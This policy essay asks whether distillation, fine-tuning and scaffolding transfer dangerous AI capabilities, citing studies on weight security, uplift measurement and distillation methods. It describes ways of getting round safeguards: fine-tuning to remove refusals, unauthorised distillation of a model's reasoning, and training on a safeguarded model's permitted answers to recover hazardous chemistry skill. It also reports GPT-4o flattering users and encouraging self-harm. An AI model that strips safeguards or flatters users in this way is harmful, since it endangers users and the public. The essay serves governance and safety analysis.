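# Should distillation, fine-tuning and agent scaffolding count as regulated transfers of dangerous AI capability?

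## Three ways to pass on a capability without passing on the weights

A few companies own the most capable AI models, and governments worry about some of what those models can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Efforts to stop these abilities from spreading have focused on the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. But other people can gain an ability without receiving that file. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. In fine-tuning, someone further trains a model that is already public. In scaffolding, a programmer writes software around a model so that it can work through a long job with tools instead of answering one question at a time. Whether the law should regulate any of these as a transfer of the ability is unsettled, and much of the answer depends on what each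 method transfers.

### Why companies guard the weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units with many connections between them. The weights are the strengths of those connections. During training, a program shows the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

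The weights file costs far more to make than to use, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, bases its case for guarding the file on that difference. A rival who wants to rebuild a leading model needs the chips, the data and the engineering tricks. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), and can then use the model unmonitored. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

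RAND also had a more practical reason, which is that weights are easier to protect than architecture or training data. The architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many staff need to know it. Much training data comes from public websites. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and most people who use them at work never need to read the whole file. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), also found know-how much harder to secure than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

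Model weights have been fairly secure so far. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft. But RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, so the record is clean only if leaks do not count as thefts. RAND's 2024 study also excluded misuse of legitimate customer access. That limit was sensible for a manual on preventing theft, but distillation and scaffolding both usually rely on customer access.

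### What a customer gets instead

Most people who build on a leading model use an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt to the model, which runs on the provider's computers and returns an output. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that weights and source code "remain controlled".

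The customer receives text, code, or an instruction to use some tool, but not the weights. They usually do not get the model's full working either, because companies that sell reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) tend to hide most of those steps. The provider can check who the customer is, screen prompts and answers, look for misuse and close the account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists these as controls a developer generally loses once it publishes the weights.

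Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best of these were less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent tests. There are also levels of access between fully closed and fully open. The table below is a shortened version of Bengio and colleagues' classification, and its right-hand column shows what each level makes possible.

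| Level of access | What the user has | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Answers inside one app or website | Distillation, slowly, from copied answers |
| API | Answers delivered to the user's own software | Distillation and scaffolding |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus a customised version on the provider's computers | All three, but the provider keeps the fine-tuned weights |
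| Open weights | The file itself | All three, with no provider in the loop |

### Which abilities count as dangerous

A capability here means what an AI system can do on a defined kind of task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may fail at a task with one attempt but succeed with fifty, or fail without a search tool but succeed with one.

Discussion of dangerous capabilities centres on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations.

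One example covers all three routes. Suppose a company has a model, which I'll call the flaw-finder, that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. This is close to real life. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, singles out the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that Chinese models able to replicate them would make break-ins faster and harder to detect. The example is also usefully awkward, because a company that wants to repair its software needs the flaw-finder just as much as an attacker does. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities so closely entwined that it remains an open question whether developers can filter out one and keep the other.

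### One model, three recipients

A rival developer could open accounts with the flaw-finder's provider, send in a very large number of code samples and ask what is wrong with each. It could then save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is distillation, with the flaw-finder as the teacher and the rival's model as the student. Only text passes from one company to the other, and the rival chooses its questions to target the skill it wants. CNAS points out that money spent on protecting weights does not prevent this, because the rival never needs them.

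According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training. The rival also needs a decent model to start from. The provider's computers must answer the rival's questions, but the provider need not know what the answers are for, and its terms of service may well forbid this use of them. Plenty of distillation is authorised. Companies do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some open-weight licences allow anyone to do it.

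The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding ability while learning little, if any, of its teacher's safety training. This seems plausible, since a rival who wants working answers has no reason to collect the teacher's refusals.

Suppose a customer, a security firm, wants its own flaw-finder. It downloads an open-weight model that already writes decent code and fine-tunes it on records of past software flaws and their repairs. This changes the weights, and the firm keeps the resulting model. The provider of the original flaw-finder plays no part. The developer of the open-weight model cooperated only by publishing it, and in practice the firm no longer needs the developer's permission.

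Calling this a transfer is a bit odd, because nothing has come from the flaw-finder. The new skill came partly from the downloaded model and partly from the security data, and the firm may not know how much came from each. Some of the ability may have been in the downloaded model all along, and bringing out such an ability is called elicitation. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests while leaving its skills roughly unchanged. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A model that refuses less has not necessarily learned anything, though the result may be equally bad for the person at risk from a break-in.

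Distillation and fine-tuning are often confused because the terms overlap. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, and it is also distillation when another model supplied the answers in the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did both at once when it fine-tuned smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

The last recipient, a small software company, trains nothing. It rents the flaw-finder through the API and writes a program around it. The program cuts a large codebase into pieces, sends them to the model one by one, runs the tests that the model proposes, records what has already failed, and uses a second copy of the model to check each suspected flaw. This program is called a scaffold, or harness. Scaffolds can be much simpler; Bengio and colleagues give the example of letting a model use a calculator for mathematics.

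The provider has sent only ordinary answers, as it does to any customer, and no weights have changed or moved. But the company now has a system that can do things the bare model could not do in a single reply. The system depends on the provider for every step, and one job may take thousands of steps. If the company gives its scaffold to someone else, the recipient gets an ordinary computer program that can't find flaws until they connect it to a model.

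### What the provider can take back

Suppose the provider decides that the flaw-finder is too dangerous to share and shuts off access. The small software company's system stops working that day. The rival's student model and the security firm's fine-tuned model keep running, because each is on its holder's own computers. A transfer is revocable if the provider can later end the recipient's use of the capability, and irrevocable otherwise.

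Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Websites that host open-weight models can take the files down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

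A dispute in the summer of 2026 involved both a transfer that OpenAI can revoke and one that it cannot. Cursor is a coding tool, in effect a commercial scaffold, that rents models from several developers. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying models, and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that one reason for the distrust was Musk's admission in court that his AI company xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs. Ending the Cursor contract would not remove whatever xAI's models learned from those outputs.

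Revoking access is less effective than this suggests. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's users will still be able to plug in their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of its user traffic at about 5%, so the scaffold already runs mostly on other models. Customers also keep whatever a model produced before the cut-off, such as a list of 200 unrepaired flaws from the flaw-finder.

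The provider cannot revoke the rival's student model, but the student does not improve when the provider improves the flaw-finder. A rival that wants the newer skills has to query the flaw-finder again or develop them itself. Meanwhile, the student can be used to train other models. According to CNAS, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability, others can distil it from that company's model without using the American original.

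Whether a transferred capability can be revoked depends more on who ends up holding the weights than on the technique used. A provider can revoke access to a model fine-tuned through its API, because the customised model never leaves the provider's computers. No one can recall a scaffold built around a downloaded open-weight model. The security firm and the small software company could each change whether their capability is revocable by choosing a different supplier.

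### Three separate questions

Arguments about these routes often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether any capability is transferred at all. For the rival's student model, the evidence is whether it finds flaws it missed before it was trained on the answers. For the security firm, the answer depends partly on what "transfer" means, since its model may have gained a skill that did not come from another model.

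Another question is how much capability is transferred. A student model might match its teacher on short, self-contained puzzles and still be very poor at a computer break-in that takes days. The amount also depends on what the recipient could already do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and they caution that many small additions can add up to a large one.

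Measurement cannot settle whether the law should treat the movement as a transfer. Regulating even a large transfer may be unwise if officials cannot detect it, or if the same rule would cover every university that fine-tunes a model for medical notes. A modest transfer may still deserve a rule if the capability is dangerous enough. Existing law also uses categories written for other goods. CNAS noted in June 2026 that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, did not regard answering prompts through an API as supplying a controlled item. On that view, the rival could buy all the answers it wanted without the provider exporting anything the controls cover.

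## How to measure what a transfer adds

Almost any use of a strong model transfers some capability, so a rule on distillation, fine-tuning or scaffolding would need a threshold. The rule could, for example, require that the method "materially" help someone break into a computer network, but that wouldn't specify how much help counts. Researchers can measure the help in several ways, and the same transfer can look large or trivial depending on which they choose.

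### The share of the gap

Take the rival that trains its own model on the flaw-finder's answers, and suppose the test is a set of 100 known software flaws. The rival's model finds 20 of them before the training and 40 afterwards. The flaw-finder, which is the source of the answers, finds 70. Gap recovered is the share of the original difference that the training closed:

Gap recovered = (score after − score before) ÷ (source model's score − score before)

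Here that is (40 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 40%. A result of 0% means the training did nothing, and 100% means the rival's model has caught up with the flaw-finder.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that Burns and colleagues introduced the formula in 2023 for a different purpose, to study how a strong model performs when trained on a weaker model's answers. In their version, the bottom score is the weak model's, and the top score is the strong model's after training on correct answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) warns that the measure is invalid if the weak model beats the top score. It is also unreliable when the two scores are close. If the flaw-finder found 22 flaws and the rival's model found 20, one lucky guess would count as recovering half the gap.

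A percentage also doesn't show how capable either model is. A model that goes from finding 2 flaws to finding 4, when the source model finds 7, has recovered 40% of the gap but is still nearly useless to an attacker. Reports therefore need to give the raw scores and a description of the test alongside the percentage.

### Compared with what?

Now suppose that anyone can download a free model that finds 35 of the 100 flaws. The rival's model finds 40, so its marginal gain over the public alternative is 5 points. Measured from 35, it has closed only a seventh of the gap to the flaw-finder. The rival's model did improve by 20 points, but anyone who only wanted to find flaws could have got 15 of those points by switching to the free model.

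*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to marginal risk, accounting for existing dangers and defences. A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds little risk, however alarming the information sounds.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, describes the open-weight models her team tested as "quite comparable" to frontier models. If that holds for a particular dangerous skill, distilling a closed model would add little to what people can already do with models they can download.

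The result of this comparison can change over time. The best free model might find 35 flaws this month and 45 next summer, in which case a transfer that adds something now would add nothing then. Earlier transfers may also have raised the baseline. If the free model reached 35 because its developer had distilled the flaw-finder, using it as the baseline would make a second distillation look harmless because of the first. That is acceptable for measuring what one more transfer adds. For judging distillation as a practice, the better baseline is the score free models would have reached if nobody had distilled anything, which is unknown.

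### Computing power and months

Gains on different tests cannot be compared directly. Finding ten more flaws may be a bigger or smaller achievement than answering ten more chemistry questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed computing power as a common unit. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to match it.

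Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) finds 20 flaws alone and 40 inside a scaffold. An evaluator then estimates how much training a similar model would need to find 40 flaws without the scaffold. If it would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The method works for all three routes. Davidson and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning, to scaffolds and to small models trained on a larger model's explanations.

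A fivefold gain in this unit means that the scaffolded model does as well on a particular test as a model trained with five times the compute. The equivalence may not hold for other tasks, because extra training tends to improve a model at many things, whereas a calculator mostly helps it with arithmetic. The estimate also requires a family of comparable models of different sizes. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds, and they say they lack high confidence in the individual ones. For some tools, the gain may be impossible to express as training compute. A web browser lets a model look up this morning's share prices, which it could not learn from any amount of extra training.

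Time saved is easier to explain to a minister. If the rival would need 14 months to develop the skill by itself and distillation takes 2, distillation saves 12 months. But if a free model with the same skill is due in 5 months, the rival is only 3 months ahead of everyone else. Those 3 months might matter a great deal in computer security, since defenders can use them to repair software. The measure's weakness is that the 14 months can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how long development would have taken without distillation. A company complaining of distillation has an obvious reason to give a higher estimate than the rival it accuses would.

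### From test scores to people in a laboratory

A model's score doesn't directly measure harm, because a person usually has to act on the answers. Researchers call the effect on that person "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the word usually means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, but avoids it as a main label because it presumes an improvement. Guerra points out that in biology, getting information out of a model is one small step, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it.

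Access to AI models can greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biological experience eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work.

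In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

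This result supports only limited conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a rare case of time savings being measured rather than guessed.

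So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from those models on those novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the effect of building scaffolds and tools on top of a model. In a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers similarly says that outsiders may need months to develop the tools that make a new model more useful. The trial therefore leaves out much of what anyone deciding whether to regulate scaffolding would need to know.

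The reason the participants did so poorly is disputed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through hands-on practice and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio published a reanalysis of the DNA-assembly task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right pieces of DNA and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a respectable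 rate for beginners. Much of the failure came earlier, at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, but they tested the models' advice, not a new group of novices. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a poor defence in any case, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

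Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a bigger effect. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This contradicts the trial less than it appears to, since writing a workable protocol is different from carrying one out. In their review of this research, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) advise against comparing such figures directly and want separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.

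Test scores may not carry over easily to real cyber attacks either, even though these need no laboratory. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people of different skill levels, half of them with 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI access mostly made too small a difference to how many completed an entire attack to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. But such trials may miss the main danger if the models need little human help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks models complete unassisted was rising quickly.

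These trials also compared people who had AI with people who had none, but a regulator needs to know how much more someone could do with the rival's new student model than with the best free one. Researchers could measure this by giving one group the student model and the other the free one, but they would need many participants to detect what may be a small difference.

A fivefold uplift at a task does not necessarily mean a fivefold increase in risk, even if the uplift is well measured. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement about a hypothetical result.

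### Adding an ability or uncovering it

Suppose the security firm's fine-tuned model also goes from finding 20 flaws to finding 40. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the training taught the model something or was only elicitation, meaning it showed a model that could already find 40 flaws what a good answer looked like.

Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one show that a model may already have the ability that training seems to add. The strong model can end up better than its teacher, and it can't have copied the extra skill from answers that lacked it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) interprets the strong model's poor score before training as a sign of ability it had not yet shown. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses gap recovered to measure how much of the strong model's potential the training brought out. A gap recovered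 of 40% can therefore reflect either an ability the model gained from elsewhere or one it had from the start.

A hint can sometimes show whether an AI agent already has the knowledge a task requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents records from real laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria, but their responses to one-sentence hints indicated that they already had the relevant knowledge. However, a well-chosen hint may contain part of the answer.

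A control experiment would help show how much the flaw-finder's answers added to the rival's student model. The rival's engineers, or an outside tester with access to the original model, could train a second copy of that model on answers from a mediocre one, or simply give the copy many attempts at each flaw. If the copy reaches 33, then 13 of the 20 points gained did not depend on the flaw-finder. Its answers added at most the other 7 on this test, and a better prompt for the copy might reduce that further.

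The difference matters for deciding whose conduct to regulate. If the flaw-finder's answers added the skill, the transfer happened when the rival collected and trained on them. If the security firm only uncovered a skill already in the model it downloaded, the developer transferred that skill when it published the weights, and a rule on fine-tuning would come too late to stop the transfer. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers would add protections before a model tests as hazardous, to allow for what later enhancements might unlock.

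## Distillation: what a model can learn from another model's answers

Distillation is worth the rival's money because the student model can learn some of the pattern behind the flaw-finder's answers, not just memorise them, and apply it to code the flaw-finder has not checked. How much the student learns depends partly on what its trainers can see of the flaw-finder, and an API customer sees far less than the owner does.

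### Learning from probabilities

A language model scores every word (strictly, every token) in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then picks one word. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used the full set of probabilities to train another network. They reasoned that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. They worked with image and speech recognition networks, but the method also works for language models.

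Take the sentence "The program copies the user's name into a fixed-size…", and pretend that only three words could come next. The flaw-finder gives "buffer" a score of 6, "array" 4 and "sandwich" 0. The probability of word i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

where z is a word's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the engineers choose. At the usual temperature of 1, "buffer" gets 87.9%, "array" 11.9% and "sandwich" 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, they get 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Raising the temperature keeps the words in the same order but enlarges the small probabilities, so that they have a noticeable effect on the student's training.

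Suppose the untrained student, also at a temperature of 2, gives the words 50%, 25% and 25%. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here that is 0.705 × ln(0.705 ÷ 0.5) + 0.260 × ln(0.260 ÷ 0.25) + 0.035 × ln(0.035 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.18. A perfect match would give 0. Training changes the student's weights to lower this number. A student that had reached 60%, 30% and 10% would score about 0.04. It would have learned that "buffer" is the best word, "array" is a reasonable second choice and "sandwich" is not a reasonable choice.

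When the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues found it better to train on that as well. The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

Loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln q of the correct word, at T = 1) + λ × T² × KL(p‖q)

where λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The T² is there because the teacher's influence on the student's weights would otherwise shrink as the temperature rose.

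Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146. After the researchers trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74 errors, closing about 91% of the gap. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, but only after the researchers corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely, using the test results to choose the correction. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3.

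In on-policy distillation, one of several later variants, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word, so the student is corrected on the sort of text it produces. This often uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps p and q in the formula and penalizes the student more for giving probability to words the teacher would almost never use. In the example, the untrained student's score rises from 0.18 to 0.31, mostly because it gave "sandwich" a 25% chance.

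All these versions need the teacher's probabilities, which are readily available to a company distilling its own model or to anyone using an open-weight teacher. A rival usually has only the text of the teacher's answers.

### What a customer can collect

When the flaw-finder completes the sentence through an API, the rival sees the word "buffer" and nothing about the alternatives. It can still train a student to predict each word the teacher wrote, with a loss of −ln q for that word. If the rival asked for the same completion a thousand times, it would get "array" about 119 times and could estimate the probabilities from the counts, but that would take a thousand requests to learn about one word. Real collections instead contain many different answers, in which similar choices come up repeatedly.

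A short answer may reveal very little about how to produce it. If the flaw-finder outputs "line 212 is unsafe", a student can learn that this line is unsafe without learning how to check the next program. Worked reasoning is much more useful because it shows which parts of the code the teacher examined, which possible flaws it dismissed and how it checked the rest. The Frontier Model Forum describes this reasoning as a prime target for unauthorised distillation. Most sellers of reasoning models hide it, so the student has to work out the missing steps from the question and the final answer. This makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. A well-explained final answer contains some of the reasoning, and the Forum reports that people also try to extract the hidden part.

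Enough logs from agents (models that use tools over many steps) could also teach a student when to run a test, which file to open next and what to do after an error. Customers usually already have logs of the tool calls and their results, because their own software runs the tools. The Forum says people who distil agents want this ability to finish whole tasks as well as the underlying reasoning. But the logs leave out the hidden reasoning between steps, and they show only the approaches the teacher happened to take.

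The teacher can also grade several answers written by the student, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version of this that used only the company's own models. Its V3 model judged pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a separate grading model on 66,000 of those pairs. A grade carries much less information than a full answer, but it concerns the student's own mistakes, which a fixed set of the teacher's answers may never address. DeepSeek used these grades only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could teach a model to exploit the grader instead of answering better.

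### How far copying goes

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT produced models that matched its style much better than its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on up to 150 million tokens, largely from conversations that people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, with lists where ChatGPT would use them. But they did no better than before on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes did worse.

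Copying did work on one of those tests, a set of factual questions that people might look up on Wikipedia, when the training data resembled the test. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the student's score to 15. Training instead on a much smaller collection, 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, raised the score from 20 to 27, which closed 64% of the gap with ChatGPT.

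Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with much stronger base models had only moderate reason to worry about imitation. That was a fair conclusion in 2023 for a business selling a general assistant. It is less reassuring for dangerous skills, because someone who wants to break into networks doesn't need a student model that is good at everything.

DeepSeek got a much larger effect with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without R1's answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

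| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
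| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The most useful comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, because it shows what R1's answers added beyond a serious attempt to train without them. The distilled model, with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, closed 78% of the gap between the self-trained model and R1 in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science. It may have closed less of the gap in science because science depends more on facts, which a small model has less room to store, but DeepSeek did not test that explanation.

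These results may overstate what the rival could achieve with the flaw-finder. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had R1's full reasoning and could select the samples it wanted. It also ran the tests itself, and all of them used short, self-contained problems, so the results are weak evidence about longer jobs.

Several differences could explain why the models distilled from R1 did so much better than those trained to imitate ChatGPT. They had stronger starting models, far more targeted data and long worked solutions to learn from. DeepSeek did not vary these one at a time, so its results don't show how much of the improvement a provider could prevent by hiding the reasoning.

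### What holds the student back

A student needs enough capacity to learn from the teacher's answers. In the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o at mathematics but is far behind it in science and programming, even though it was trained on the same 800,000 samples as the larger students. Prior training also matters. Gudibande and colleagues got steady improvements from using a larger base model and hardly any from adding more ChatGPT conversations. They argued that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. If so, much distillation would be closer to elicitation than to transfer.

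The most systematic study of these limits comes from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distilled models ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's cross-entropy, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Lower is better. In simplified form, their law is

L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

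L is cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are constants the researchers fitted to their experimental results. A bigger student or more data shrinks the second term, so the student gets closer to the teacher. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate and grows as the teacher improves.

A better teacher gives the student a better target, but one that is harder to match. Past some point, the added difficulty outweighs the benefit, and a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

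A rival still has reason to prefer a strong teacher to a mediocre one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which studies training on worked reasoning, recommends choosing the better-performing teacher when the candidates differ substantially. But it recommends first checking that distillation improves on what the student could already do, because sometimes it does not.

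Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation saves computing power. If a developer has to build a teacher just to train one student, it would do better to train the student directly. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. The rival meets the first condition, since somebody else has paid to build the flaw-finder. With enough data and compute, ordinary training catches up, so a developer with a huge budget gains less from copying, at least on this measure. Apple's students learned from full probabilities on ordinary web text, so the law may not predict how well a student learns cyber skills from API answers.

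A student may not learn to do tasks that nobody asked the teacher to do. ChatGPT's imitators improved only on tests that their training data covered. A student that had seen the flaw-finder review thousands of short code samples might therefore be poor at choosing which of 300 computers on a network to examine first. The network that recognised unseen 3s is a partial exception, but it had the teacher's full probabilities and a problem with only ten possible answers. A student can generalise from the teacher's text to closely related tasks, but this creates a problem for safeguards that block only dangerous answers.

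### Hazardous chemistry from permitted answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model. Training directly on harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards still made a difference.

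The 40% figure is based on written instructions that nobody carried out. A language model scored each response by comparing it with reference answers. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two responses was better, but it lowered its scores for only about half of the errors that the researchers had planted. In chemistry, one missed error can make a whole procedure worthless, so recovering 40% of the gap in scores does not necessarily mean recovering 40% of the practical ability.

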